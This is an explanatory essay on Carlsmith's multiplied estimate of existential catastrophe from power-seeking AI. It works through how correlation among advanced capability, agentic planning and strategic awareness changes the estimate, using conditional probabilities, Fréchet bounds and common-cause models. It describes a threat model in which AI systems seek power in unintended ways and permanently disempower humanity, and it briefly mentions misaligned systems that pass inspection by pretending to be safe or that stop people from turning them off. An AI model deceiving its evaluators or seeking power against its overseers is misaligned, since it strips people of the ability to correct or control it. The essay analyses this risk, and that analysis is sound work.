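# How correlation among capability, planning and strategic awareness changes multiplied estimates of AI catastrophe

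## The multiplied estimate and where the three properties enter it

Some researchers believe that advanced AI systems could escape human control and do lasting harm to humanity, and several of them have estimated how likely this is. A common method is to list the premises that must all hold for such a disaster to happen, give each one a probability, and multiply the probabilities to get a multiplied-premise estimate.

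The best-known multiplied estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He multiplied six probabilities and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Extinction would count, and so, in his view, would a permanent loss of human control to machines, which is the case he examines.

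Carlsmith worries about systems with three properties, which he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They have advanced capability, meaning they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They do agentic planning, meaning they use models of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. And they have strategic awareness, a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining or keeping power would bring about.

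If planning and strategic awareness always came with capability, any AI able to outdo the best scientists would also make plans and understand power. Would the 5% estimate then be too low, too high or unaffected?

Whether Carlsmith's 5% should change depends on exactly what he multiplied. If he gave the three properties separate probabilities and multiplied them as if the properties were unrelated, 5% is too low, because the properties are linked. A critic might instead say that three demanding properties deserve three separate discounts and that he applied only one, which would make 5% too high. Or Carlsmith may have allowed for the link when he chose his numbers, in which case the link is no reason to change the estimate.

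### The six premises

All six premises are about what happens by 2070. Carlsmith picked that date so that he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to see whether the claims came true. He gave each premise a probability that assumes all the premises before it are true. Multiplying these probabilities down the list gives the chance that every premise up to that point is true, and the drop at each step is the chance that this premise is the first false one.

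| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Chain holds up to here | Chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems | 80% | 52.0% | 13.0% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
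| 4. Damage: some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The probabilities of the breaks add up to about 95%, which is the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Carlsmith also wrote the argument in that positive form, as a list of ways things could turn out fine, in case pessimistic wording was biasing his estimates.

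Most of the optimism comes from the 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070 and from the alignment difficulty step, which lowers the running product by another 31 percentage points. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power on any input, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaved acceptably on the inputs it would actually receive after release. He also doubted that many misaligned systems would look good enough to deploy. One might pass inspection by pretending to be safe, but he regarded that as a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be watching for.

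He put damage at 65% because he thought that, if the earlier premises hold, people are probably building systems that would misbehave and are tempted to use them anyway. He weighed this against the warnings that smaller failures would provide, possible limits on what the systems could do, and the strong interest that companies and governments have in avoiding trillion-dollar mistakes. On disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the end of human control, and that the world might still respond effectively at that stage. He had given little thought to the last premise, which he put at 95%.

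He was not confident in these numbers. When he used his low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending, among other things, on his mood. He also treated the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

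### The later revisions

In a note added to his text in May 2022, Carlsmith wrote that his overall estimate had risen to above 10%. He gave no new figures for the six premises, so it is unclear which of them had changed.

In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced on 22 March a version for publication that was less than half as long as the original. Oxford University Press published it as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The chapter's headline figure is "greater than 10%", double the 2021 estimate and the same as the figure in the 2022 note.

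The conclusion, which Carlsmith quoted in the announcement, is worded more loosely than the 2021 list and refers to his lifetime instead of a fixed year. He thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents will become feasible in that time, which fits his earlier 65%, and he expects strong incentives to create and deploy them. He finds it plausible that they will be hard to align, that people will deploy them anyway, and that attempts to contain the problem will fail. The steps and their order are unchanged from 2021. The 2021 numbers remain the useful ones for studying how the multiplication works, because each premise has its own figure and the figures multiply to the stated total.

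### What the three properties mean

Much depends on how demanding the definitions are, and they are less demanding than a reader might expect.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power when done at an advanced level, such as research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or strategy in business, war or politics. One field is enough, so the system need not match humans at everything or be a "superintelligence". It may consist of many smaller systems working together, provided that the combination can more or less fully automate the tasks. Carlsmith set the bar low on purpose because he wanted a condition that a dangerous system would have to meet, and he accepted that some systems meeting it would not be very threatening.

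His model for agentic planning is a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. The traveller has a picture of how actions lead to outcomes and uses it to choose actions that lead to the outcome they want. An AI system plans agentically if it does something close enough to this that one can predict its behaviour in the same way. Carlsmith's examples draw the line more clearly than the definition does:

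- MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan moves, qualifies. So do its relatives AlphaZero and AlphaGo and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars.
- Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. They bring about outcomes without planning for them.
- AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, was unclear to him in 2021. It carried out complex strategies over long stretches of play, but he could not tell whether it represented the long-term consequences of its actions and acted in light of them.
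- GPT-3, an early language model, was unclear too. Its outputs alone could not settle whether planning lay behind them.

A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as a planner only if it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own.

Strategic awareness requires a planner's models of the world to be broad and accurate enough for it to predict, about as well as a human could, things such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. Self-driving cars also lacked it, at least as Carlsmith understood them in 2021, because they combined a rather limited map of the world with short-term predictions about traffic. A language model might contain a lot of information about power and still lack strategic awareness if it does not use that information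 to make plans.

Carlsmith defines strategic awareness as a feature of agentic planners, so a system cannot have it without also planning. A calculation that treats the two properties as independent therefore contradicts their definitions. AlphaGo shows that a system can plan without strategic awareness. Capability is logically separate from both, since the definitions allow a machine that beats the best human researchers and does no planning at all.

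Carlsmith does not assume that an agentic planner maximises a mathematical function or plans in every situation. It need not act directly in the world, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant across circumstances. A system that adopts a goal when given a task, plans hard until the task is finished, and then has no goal is an agentic planner in his sense.

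Goal stability, the pursuit of the same objectives across situations and over time, is therefore not one of the three properties, though other writers add it. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) matched Carlsmith's agentic planning with "goal-directedness", the consistent pursuit of goals over long periods. She matched his strategic awareness with situational awareness, a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. She notes that the two sets of claims are closely related but not identical. The differences are large enough to change a probability. A system could know that it is an AI in training without knowing what it could do with a million dollars, and a system with short-lived goals could meet Carlsmith's definition of planning but not her definition of goal-directedness. Carlsmith's 65% therefore does not apply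 to her list of preconditions.

### Conditional and joint probability

The phrase "if all the premises before it are true" does a lot of work in Carlsmith's method, and an everyday case shows why.

Suppose that it rains on 30 mornings out of 100, and that the bus is late on 18 of those 30. On the 70 dry mornings it is late only 7 times. Three different probabilities describe the late bus:

- The stand-alone probability, with nothing assumed about the weather, is 25%, because the bus is late on 25 mornings out of 100.
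- The conditional probability, on the assumption that it is raining, is 18 out of 30, or 60%.
- The joint probability of rain and a late bus together is 18 out of 100, or 18%.

The probability that it rains and the bus is late is the chance of rain times the chance of a late bus given rain, or 30% × 60% = 18%. Using the overall chance of a late bus instead gives 30% × 25% = 7.5%, less than half the true value. This shortcut works only when the two events are independent, meaning that a late bus is equally likely whether or not it rains. Here rain makes a late bus more likely, so the events are positively correlated and the shortcut gives too low a figure.

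The correct rule extends to any number of claims. With a vertical bar for "given", it reads, for three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

It holds for any claims whatever, correlated or not. Nobody has to assume independence in order to use it.

Carlsmith applied this rule by writing the conditions into his premises, so that his premise on incentives ends with "| (1)" and his premise on damage with "| (1)–(3)". He also uses it in his comments, where he writes that the probability of high-impact failures goes up a lot once one grants strong incentives and alignment difficulty. On disempowerment, he writes that things already look dire in a world where misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, even though the step from there to total loss of control is large.

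The dependence shows in his appendix, where he dropped the incentives premise and compressed the argument into three. He kept feasibility at 65% but lowered alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. He merged the remaining steps into one premise at 20%, and the product again came to about 5%.

The two versions together imply a 15% probability of alignment difficulty without strong incentives, a figure Carlsmith does not state. The probability is 40% with strong incentives and 35% overall, and strong incentives have a probability of 80%, so the figure without them has to be 15%, since 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35. The gap between 40% and 15% reflects a strong positive correlation between incentives and alignment difficulty, which the 40% in the main list already includes.

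(The three-premise product is 4.6% before rounding, a little under the 5.1% of the longer list. Strictly that cannot be right, because a list that asks for less cannot be less probable. Carlsmith says himself that differences of this size are in the noise.)

Carlsmith's formula therefore does not ignore correlation, though his numbers still might. He warns that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the later ones as less correlated than they are. This mistake is part of what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many stages, multiplies the stages' probabilities, and gets an estimate that is too low.

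### Where the properties enter

All three properties enter together at premise 1. Carlsmith's 65% is his estimate of the joint probability that it becomes feasible to build a system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He does not estimate each property separately and multiply the results, which could have led to an error about how they correlate. A critic who multiplies the 65% by further probabilities for planning and awareness therefore counts the same uncertainty twice.

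The evidence Carlsmith mentions for the 65% is mostly about capability. A model by Ajeya Cotra, from Open Philanthropy's research on AI timelines, gave more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 54% for parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. Experts surveyed in the 2010s gave a median of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording of the question, to machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. These forecasts concern what machines will achieve and do not separately cover whether the machines will make plans or understand power. Carlsmith calls the 65% his own subjective forecast and does not break it down, so it is unclear how much, if anything, he took off for planning and awareness.

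Carlsmith had some reason not to worry about this at premise 1, which covers only whether people could build such a system at a bearable cost. Premise 2 covers whether they would have reason to build it, and there the doubt about planning and awareness becomes explicit. Carlsmith assumes there will be strong incentives to automate powerful tasks in general, but he is uncertain whether those incentives extend to systems that plan and are strategically aware. He gives an 80% probability that they do. He writes that the remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that the combination of planning and awareness is not all that useful or necessary, even for tasks that seem to call for it.

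Carlsmith uses "incentives" in an unusually wide sense, in which there can be incentives to make something with a property that nobody wants. If people will pay good money for tables, and flammable wood is the only material for making them, or the cheapest, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay as much or more for a fire-resistant one.

Premise 2 can come true in three ways. Developers may want planning and awareness because they are useful. Planning and awareness may be part of the most efficient available way to build something else developers want. Or they may arise as byproducts in any sufficiently sophisticated system, whatever its makers intended. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and says he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems have no special usefulness for the tasks people care about. All three routes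 count toward the 80%, so if training at large scale produces planning and awareness along with capability, that is a reason to raise the 80% rather than add a new factor to the chain.

Carlsmith had several reasons for keeping the 20%. Translating languages and classifying proteins did not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level machines had reached in 2021, and perhaps most valuable tasks will turn out the same way. Specialised systems may need less of both. Developers who understand the dangers of APS systems have a motive to build something else. He also distrusted his own sense of which tasks need which abilities. People have often argued that a machine will need some ability for a task because humans use it, and his impression was that such claims have a poor record. For example, it would have been natural to expect self-driving cars to need a broad understanding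 of what is going on around them, but the cars of 2021 did not have much.

Modular design is another reason to doubt premise 2, but only a partial one. A company might automate the work of a chief executive with a collection of modest systems. One forecasts the earnings a plan would bring, another generates plans that score well on the forecast, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into jobs. No single system is designed to run the company, but Carlsmith counts the collection as a whole as planning and strategically aware. Modular design would make premise 2 false only if collections that don't amount to APS systems did nearly all the important work.

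The six numbers then fall into two groups. The part of the estimate that concerns the properties is

0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

and the part that concerns what happens once there are strong incentives to build APS systems is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0988.

Their product is the 5.1% of the original estimate. This split limits how far an argument about correlation among the properties can raise the estimate by itself. Even if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, and planning and awareness were certain to come with capability, the 0.52 would rise to 1 and the total to only 9.88%. Carlsmith's revised figure is above 10%, so he must have raised at least one of the later probabilities or his estimate of the risk from catastrophes outside the six premises.

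The limit holds only if the 0.0988 stays fixed, and it might not. The four probabilities behind that figure are conditional on the first two premises being true, and it can matter why those premises are true. The difficulty of alignment may differ between a world in which developers choose to build planning systems because they are useful and one in which planning appears in every capable system whether anyone wants it or not.

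## Calculating the joint probability under independence, correlation and a common cause

Carlsmith did not give separate probabilities for capability, planning and strategic awareness, so this section uses illustrative ones to show how much the link between them could matter. The figures are a 65% chance that the most advanced AI systems of 2070 have advanced capability, an 80% chance that they plan, and an 80% chance that they have an accurate picture of power.

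Carlsmith counts only systems that plan as strategically aware. The awareness claim here drops that condition because one case treats planning and awareness as independent. The example also assumes that if all three claims are true, Carlsmith's first two premises are true, so the joint probability of the three claims replaces his 0.52.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Write down the stand-alone probability of each claim.
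2. Multiply these probabilities to get the joint probability under independence.
3. Find the highest and lowest joint probabilities that the stand-alone probabilities allow.
4. Decide how the claims are linked, put the link into conditional probabilities, and check that these still average out to the stand-alone probabilities.
5. Multiply the joint probability by the probability of the rest of the argument, which for Carlsmith's last four premises is 0.0988.

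Under independence, the joint probability is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 41.6%. Multiplying by 0.0988 gives a 4.1% chance of catastrophe, one percentage point below Carlsmith's 5.1%.

### The limits on a joint probability

If capability is present in 65 of 100 equally likely futures, and planning and awareness are each present in 80, all three can be present together in at most 65, because only 65 have capability. The joint probability reaches 65% if every future with capability also has planning and awareness.

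The joint probability is at least 25%, and it equals 25% when no future lacks more than one property. Capability is missing from 35 futures, planning from 20 and awareness from 20, so in that case 75 futures lack a property and the other 25 have all three. If some futures lack more than one property, more than 25 have all three.

The same reasoning works for any number of claims. With n claims, whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

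Highest joint probability = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

Lowest joint probability = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative

The Fréchet inequalities give bounds on the joint probability even if we don't know how the claims are linked. The three probabilities in the example add up to 2.25, and subtracting 2 gives the lower bound, 0.25.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Carlsmith's argument as an example of a conjunctive model, in which a disaster can be no more probable than the least probable condition it requires.

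Logicians usually express the lower limit in terms of uncertainty, which is 100% minus a claim's probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to the philosopher Patrick Suppes. The uncertainties in the example are 35%, 20% and 20%, which add up to 75%, so the probability that all three properties are present is at least 25%.

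Definitions can narrow the limits on the joint probability. Suppose awareness requires planning, as Carlsmith says, and each has a probability of 80%. Every future with awareness then has planning, and because the two are equally probable, every future with planning also has awareness. Their joint probability is therefore 80%, not the 64% that independence would give. Adding capability, at 65%, gives a joint probability between 45% and 65%. If capability is independent of the other two, the result is 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%, the same as Carlsmith's figure for his first two premises.

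The joint probability falls below the independent 41.6% only if the properties are negatively correlated. This could happen if narrow, specialised tools turned out to be the quickest route to beating human experts, since developers might then have the least reason to build planners in the futures with the most capability. Positive correlation is the more common assumption, however, and it pushes the joint probability towards 65%.

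### A common cause

Two things can be correlated because one causes the other, or because a third thing causes both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach illustrated the second case with a travelling theatre company in *The Direction of Time* (1956). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through the example with numbers.

The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants, and now and then they share tainted food. Suppose that the food is tainted on 10% of nights. On those nights each actor falls ill with a probability of 80%, and on other nights with a probability of 10%. Each actor's overall probability of illness is

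0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17

If the two illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9% of nights. The correct method is to work out each kind of night separately and add the results:

Tainted food: 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.064

Good food: 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.009

The total is 7.3%, about two and a half times the figure under independence. The actors' probabilities can be multiplied within each kind of night because the food is the only link between their illnesses. Anyone who knows the food was tainted learns nothing more about the man's health from hearing that the lady is ill. Reichenbach said that the food "screens off" one illness from the other.

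In AI, the common cause could be the scale of training, meaning the amount of computation and data used. In 2021, Carlsmith described how this might happen. A system trained very hard on a task that doesn't obviously require planning, such as predicting text, might learn to plan because planning is so useful, even if its designers don't expect it. He also thought that a system trained on large amounts of internet text would be hard to keep ignorant of its strategic situation. Strategic awareness may therefore come with scale even more reliably than planning does.

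In the illustrative common-cause model, there is a 65% probability that scaling goes far enough to produce advanced capability. For simplicity, the systems have advanced capability if and only if this happens. If it does, planning has a probability of 95% and strategic awareness 98%.

The probabilities for futures in which scaling falls short are not a free choice, because planning and awareness must each come to 80% overall. For planning, call the missing probability x:

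0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × x = 0.80

This gives x = 0.52, so planning is 95% probable if scaling goes far enough and 52% probable if it does not. The corresponding probabilities for awareness are 98% and 47%, with the second calculated in the same way.

A forecaster who doesn't hold the stand-alone probabilities fixed can mistake a change in them for an effect of correlation. Suppose the forecaster raises the probability of planning from 80% to 95% in futures where scaling succeeds and leaves it at 80% in the others. The stand-alone probability of planning is now about 90%, since 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 0.90. The total goes up, but part of the increase comes from the higher probability of planning, which would raise the independent product as well.

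The joint probability is now easy to calculate:

0.65 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.605

Futures in which scaling falls short add nothing to the joint probability, because they lack capability by assumption. The table shows the joint probability for this case and the others, and the total probability of catastrophe each implies if the combined probability of the later premises stays at 0.0988.

| Assumption about the three properties | Joint probability | Estimate of catastrophe |
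|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 25.0% | 2.5% |
| Independent | 41.6% | 4.1% |
| Common cause | 60.5% | 6.0% |
| Upper limit | 65.0% | 6.4% |

Assuming a common cause instead of independence raises the estimate by almost half, from 4.1% to 6.0%. This difference is small compared with Carlsmith's own range of about 1% to 40%. His estimate of 5.1% is about halfway between the independence estimate and the upper limit.

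Two simplifications in the model deserve a check. One is that capability and scaling are the same claim. In practice scaling might go far and still fail to produce systems that beat the best humans, or a new method might produce them without it. Suppose that capability has a probability of 90% if scaling goes far enough and 19% if it does not, which keeps it at 65% overall. Both kinds of future now contribute:

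Scaling succeeds: 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.545

Scaling falls short: 0.35 × 0.19 × 0.52 × 0.47 = 0.016

Loosening the link between capability and scale lowers the joint probability to 56% and the estimate of catastrophe to 5.5%. This removes about a quarter of the increase that the common cause produced.

The other simplification is that scale screens off planning from awareness, which it may not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two events have two separate common causes, knowing about one of them leaves the events correlated through the other. A training method that encourages both planning and awareness could be a second common cause, but it would make little difference in this example. If scaling succeeds, the limits above put the joint probability of planning and awareness between 93% and 95%. The joint probability of all three properties is therefore between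 60.5% and 61.8%, however planning and awareness are linked within those futures.

### Why longer lists depend more on the assumption

Some writers add goal stability to the list of dangerous properties. Suppose its stand-alone probability is 60%, rising to 75% if scaling goes far enough. It must then be about 32% if scaling falls short, because 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.32 ≈ 0.60. Whether goal stability should be a factor at all is a separate question.

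| Assumption about the four properties | Joint probability | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 25.0% | 2.5% |
| Common cause | 45.4% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit | 60.0% | 5.9% |

Adding a fourth property raises the ratio of the common-cause figure to the independent one from 1.5 to 1.8, and widens the gap between the limits from 40 percentage points to 60.

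Each new claim with a probability below 1 reduces the independent product. The upper limit falls only if the new claim is less probable than every earlier one. In the example, adding goal stability at 60% lowers the upper limit from 65% to 60% and the independent product from 41.6% to 25%. The lower limit drops by each new claim's uncertainty, which is 1 minus its probability, until it reaches zero. If three premises each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 3/11, and a fourth such premise raises that maximum to 4/11.

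The pattern is easiest to see if every claim has the same probability, say 80%.

| Number of claims, each 80% probable | Lower limit | Independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 6 | 0% | 26% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% | 80% |

If two claims are each 80% likely, a forecaster who wrongly assumes they are independent can be out by 16 percentage points. With ten such claims, assuming independence gives a joint probability of 11%, while the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. A forecaster can therefore make almost any outcome look improbable by splitting a property into more and more parts and multiplying their probabilities as if the parts were unrelated.

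### The most that positive correlation can add

The upper limit also shows how much the independent product could understate the joint probability. Divide the smallest probability by the product:

Largest factor = smallest probability ÷ product of all the probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of the three properties gives 0.416, but their joint probability could be as high as 0.65 if they were correlated. Positive correlation among them can therefore raise the estimate by at most 56% (0.65 ÷ 0.416 = 1.56).

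The formula has a simpler form. The smallest probability appears in the product on the bottom as well as on the top, so it cancels:

Largest factor = 1 ÷ product of all the probabilities except the smallest

For the example this is 1 ÷ (0.80 × 0.80), which is again 1.56. The 65% probability for capability does not affect the factor. If it were 5%, the joint probability would be far lower under every assumption, but perfect correlation would still multiply the independent figure by 1.56.

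This form also shows why the factor shrinks as the probabilities approach 1. If planning and awareness each had a probability of 90%, the factor would be 1 ÷ 0.81 = 1.23. At 99% each it would be 1.02, so a forecaster that sure of both could ignore the correlation.

At the other extreme, the factor can be very large. If two safety valves each fail once in a thousand uses, independence gives a joint failure once in a million uses. A shared fault, such as a bad batch of metal, could make it once in a thousand. Engineers who study rare failures have long worried about dependence for this reason. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) applies several assumptions about dependence to a textbook pressure tank with six components that can fail. Each component's failure rate is given as a range, so the results are ranges too. Assuming independence,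 the tank's failure probability is between 2.9 and 4.1 in 100,000. With no assumption about dependence, the range is 2.5 to 19 in 100,000, which raises the top figure more than fourfold. The factor formula does not apply directly to the tank, because some of its failures need several faults at once and others need only one.

The formula applies only to stand-alone probabilities, so it cannot be used on Carlsmith's six numbers, which are conditional. Dividing the smallest of them, 40%, by their product, 5.1%, gives a factor of nearly 8, but this does not mean that correlation could raise his estimate to 40%.

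### From a correlation coefficient to a joint probability

Researchers often express the link between two things as a correlation coefficient. For two yes-or-no claims it is 0 if they are independent, 1 if they are always true together and false together, and −1 if exactly one of them is always true. If ρ stands for the coefficient, the joint probability of claims A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + ρ × √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

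If two factors have probabilities p and q and correlation coefficient ρ, their joint probability is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). The first term is the joint probability under independence, and the second corrects for correlation. For capability at 65% and planning at 80%, the independent product is 0.52 and the square root is about 0.19. A coefficient of 0.3 therefore gives a joint probability of 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.577, or about 58%.

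The limits on the joint probability also limit the correlation coefficient, which for capability and planning must lie between −0.37 and 0.68. With a coefficient of 0.9, the same formula gives a joint probability of 69%, which is higher than the probability of capability alone. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which claims with probabilities of 30% and 20% and a coefficient of −1 produce a joint probability of −12%. They replace the result with the nearest Fréchet limit whenever a coefficient is out of range. This avoids impossible answers, but a forecaster who has to do it should probably ask why the coefficient didn't fit the probabilities.

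A coefficient of 1 is possible only if the two claims have the same probability. Azzone, Bechi and Sbaiz (2026) showed this from the same limits in *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction*. If capability is 65% probable and planning is 80% probable, some futures must have planning without capability. "Perfectly correlated" can then only mean that every future with capability also has planning, which gives a coefficient of 0.68.

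Azzone and his colleagues also measured correlation coefficients in temperature data. For each of six continents, they marked the months since 1940 that were far warmer than the 1960–1990 average for that time of year. The coefficients between pairs of continents ranged from 0 to 0.48, and they attribute the positive correlation to global warming, a common cause. They had more than a thousand months of data. A forecaster of AI catastrophe cannot count how often capability and planning occur together across many futures, so any coefficient in such a forecast is a judgement.

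Another way to express the judgement is as a weighted average of the two extreme cases, which avoids impossible values. *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017) proves that every possible joint distribution of two yes-or-no claims is such an average.

The joint probability of capability and planning can range from 45% to 65%, so a forecaster can estimate where in that range the true value is likely to be. On the scale that follows from *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins*, independence is 35% of the way up the range, at 52%, and the common-cause model is 84% of the way up, at 62%. Every position on this scale is possible, whereas some other coefficients have values that cannot occur with the given marginal probabilities.

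With three or more claims, the correlation coefficients between pairs do not determine the joint probability. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, the three claims could be that the first lands heads, that the second lands heads, and that the two match. Any two of these claims are independent, so every coefficient is zero. All three are true when both coins land heads, which has a probability of 25%, but multiplying their stand-alone probabilities gives 12.5%. A common-cause model avoids this problem because its conditional probabilities determine the joint probability of any number of claims.

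### Same joint probability, different causes

The properties can also be correlated through a chain, in which capability makes planning more probable and planning makes awareness more probable. Suppose planning again has a probability of 95% with capability and 52% without it. Suppose also that awareness has a probability of 98% in systems that plan and 8% in systems that don't, which keeps it at 80% overall. The joint probability is then 0.65 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 60.5%, the same as in the common-cause model.

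Both calculations use a general rule set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Under certain conditions, the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. The direct cause of awareness is scale in the common-cause model and planning in the chain. The two models happen to give the same probability that all three properties are present, but they give different probabilities for the other futures. The coefficient between planning and awareness is 0.31 in the common-cause model and 0.90 in the chain.

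The difference matters as soon as somebody learns something new or changes something. The table gives the probability of awareness in several situations.

| Situation | Awareness, common cause | Awareness, chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has learned or changed anything | 80% | 80% |
| Researchers discover that the systems plan | 86% | 98% |
| Researchers discover that the systems do not plan | 55% | 8% |
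| Developers remove planning from the systems | 80% | 8% |
| Developers build planning into the systems | 80% | 98% |

In the common-cause model, discovering that the systems do not plan lowers the probability that scaling went far enough from 65% to 16%, which makes awareness less probable too. Deliberately removing planning has no such effect, because it changes neither the scale of training nor any awareness that came with it.

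The barometer is a well-known example of the same distinction. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. The storm is just as likely if the barometer is broken and fails to fall, or if someone holds up the mercury.

In the theory of causal models, an intervention replaces whatever normally determines a variable and leaves the other relationships alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a gas grill, where the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Setting the flame to low by intervention means replacing the equation for the flame with the value "low". The meat then cooks rare, but the gas level does not change, because the flame has no effect on it. In the AI example, removing planning from a system likewise affects only what planning causes.

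For an estimate that requires all three properties, removing planning reduces the joint probability to zero in both models. The probability of systems that have advanced capability and strategic awareness but do not plan is still 64% in the common-cause model, compared with 5% in the chain. A developer who expected the chain but faced the common cause would have many more systems that needed only planning, perhaps from a user's own software, to become APS systems.

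Evidence about two properties can also change the probability of the third. Suppose researchers find that systems both plan and are strategically aware, but do not yet know whether they will outperform the best humans. In the common-cause model, the probability of capability rises from 65% to 88%. In the chain model it rises only to 77%, the same as after learning about planning alone, because once planning is known, awareness adds no information about capability. Even at 88%, there is a 12% chance that the systems will not outperform the best humans. Similarly, in the theatre company, tainted food is the cause on about 88% of the nights when both actors are ill, and on the rest their illnesses are a coincidence.

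Probabilities alone cannot settle which causal explanation is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that a factor can satisfy all of Reichenbach's probability conditions without being a common cause. The worked example has this problem because it treats sufficient scale and advanced capability as the same claim. Its numbers would also fit a world in which capability itself produces planning and awareness, however developers achieve that capability. In that world, limiting the size of training runs would not prevent planning and awareness if developers could reach the same capability with better algorithms.

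## Checking whether the properties rise together in AI models

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect planning and strategic awareness in capable AI systems: these properties are useful, available training techniques may produce them, and they may arise as byproducts. Each reason implies a different link with capability, and so a different prediction about how real models should behave.

### What each reason predicts

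Carlsmith argued that planning helps most in complicated, unfamiliar settings with few chances for trial and error, such as launching a product or fighting a war. Strategic awareness helps with anything that involves other people and their aims. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. On this view, developers build systems that plan because customers will pay for what those systems can do. The link between capability and planning would weaken if tools that don't plan did the same work equally well.

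The argument from training techniques is that many useful tasks have little training data, so the cheapest way to automate them may be to build systems that learn new tasks quickly. The best way to build such systems may be to train agents in simulated environments and then adapt them to particular jobs. That training process would produce capability, planning and awareness together, though a different process might not.

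If the properties are byproducts, developers' wishes matter much less. A system might even infer strategically important facts from data that seemed harmless to the people who supplied it. The common-cause model represents this case.

These reasons overlap, as Carlsmith thought byproducts were more likely if planning is very useful, but in principle they can be told apart. If scale is the cause, larger models should plan better and be more aware than smaller ones in the same family. If demand is the cause, planning should vary with what each developer was trying to build. If training techniques are the cause, planning should change when the technique does, even if model size stays the same.

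Carlsmith's doubts about premise 2, which concern specialised systems and guesses about which abilities a task needs, are reasons to expect a weaker link between the properties. He gave examples besides self-driving cars of how such guesses can mislead. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, which looks like planning but may not be. In 2021 nobody could say whether the language models that wrote complex code were doing high-level planning, though the task seemed to require it.

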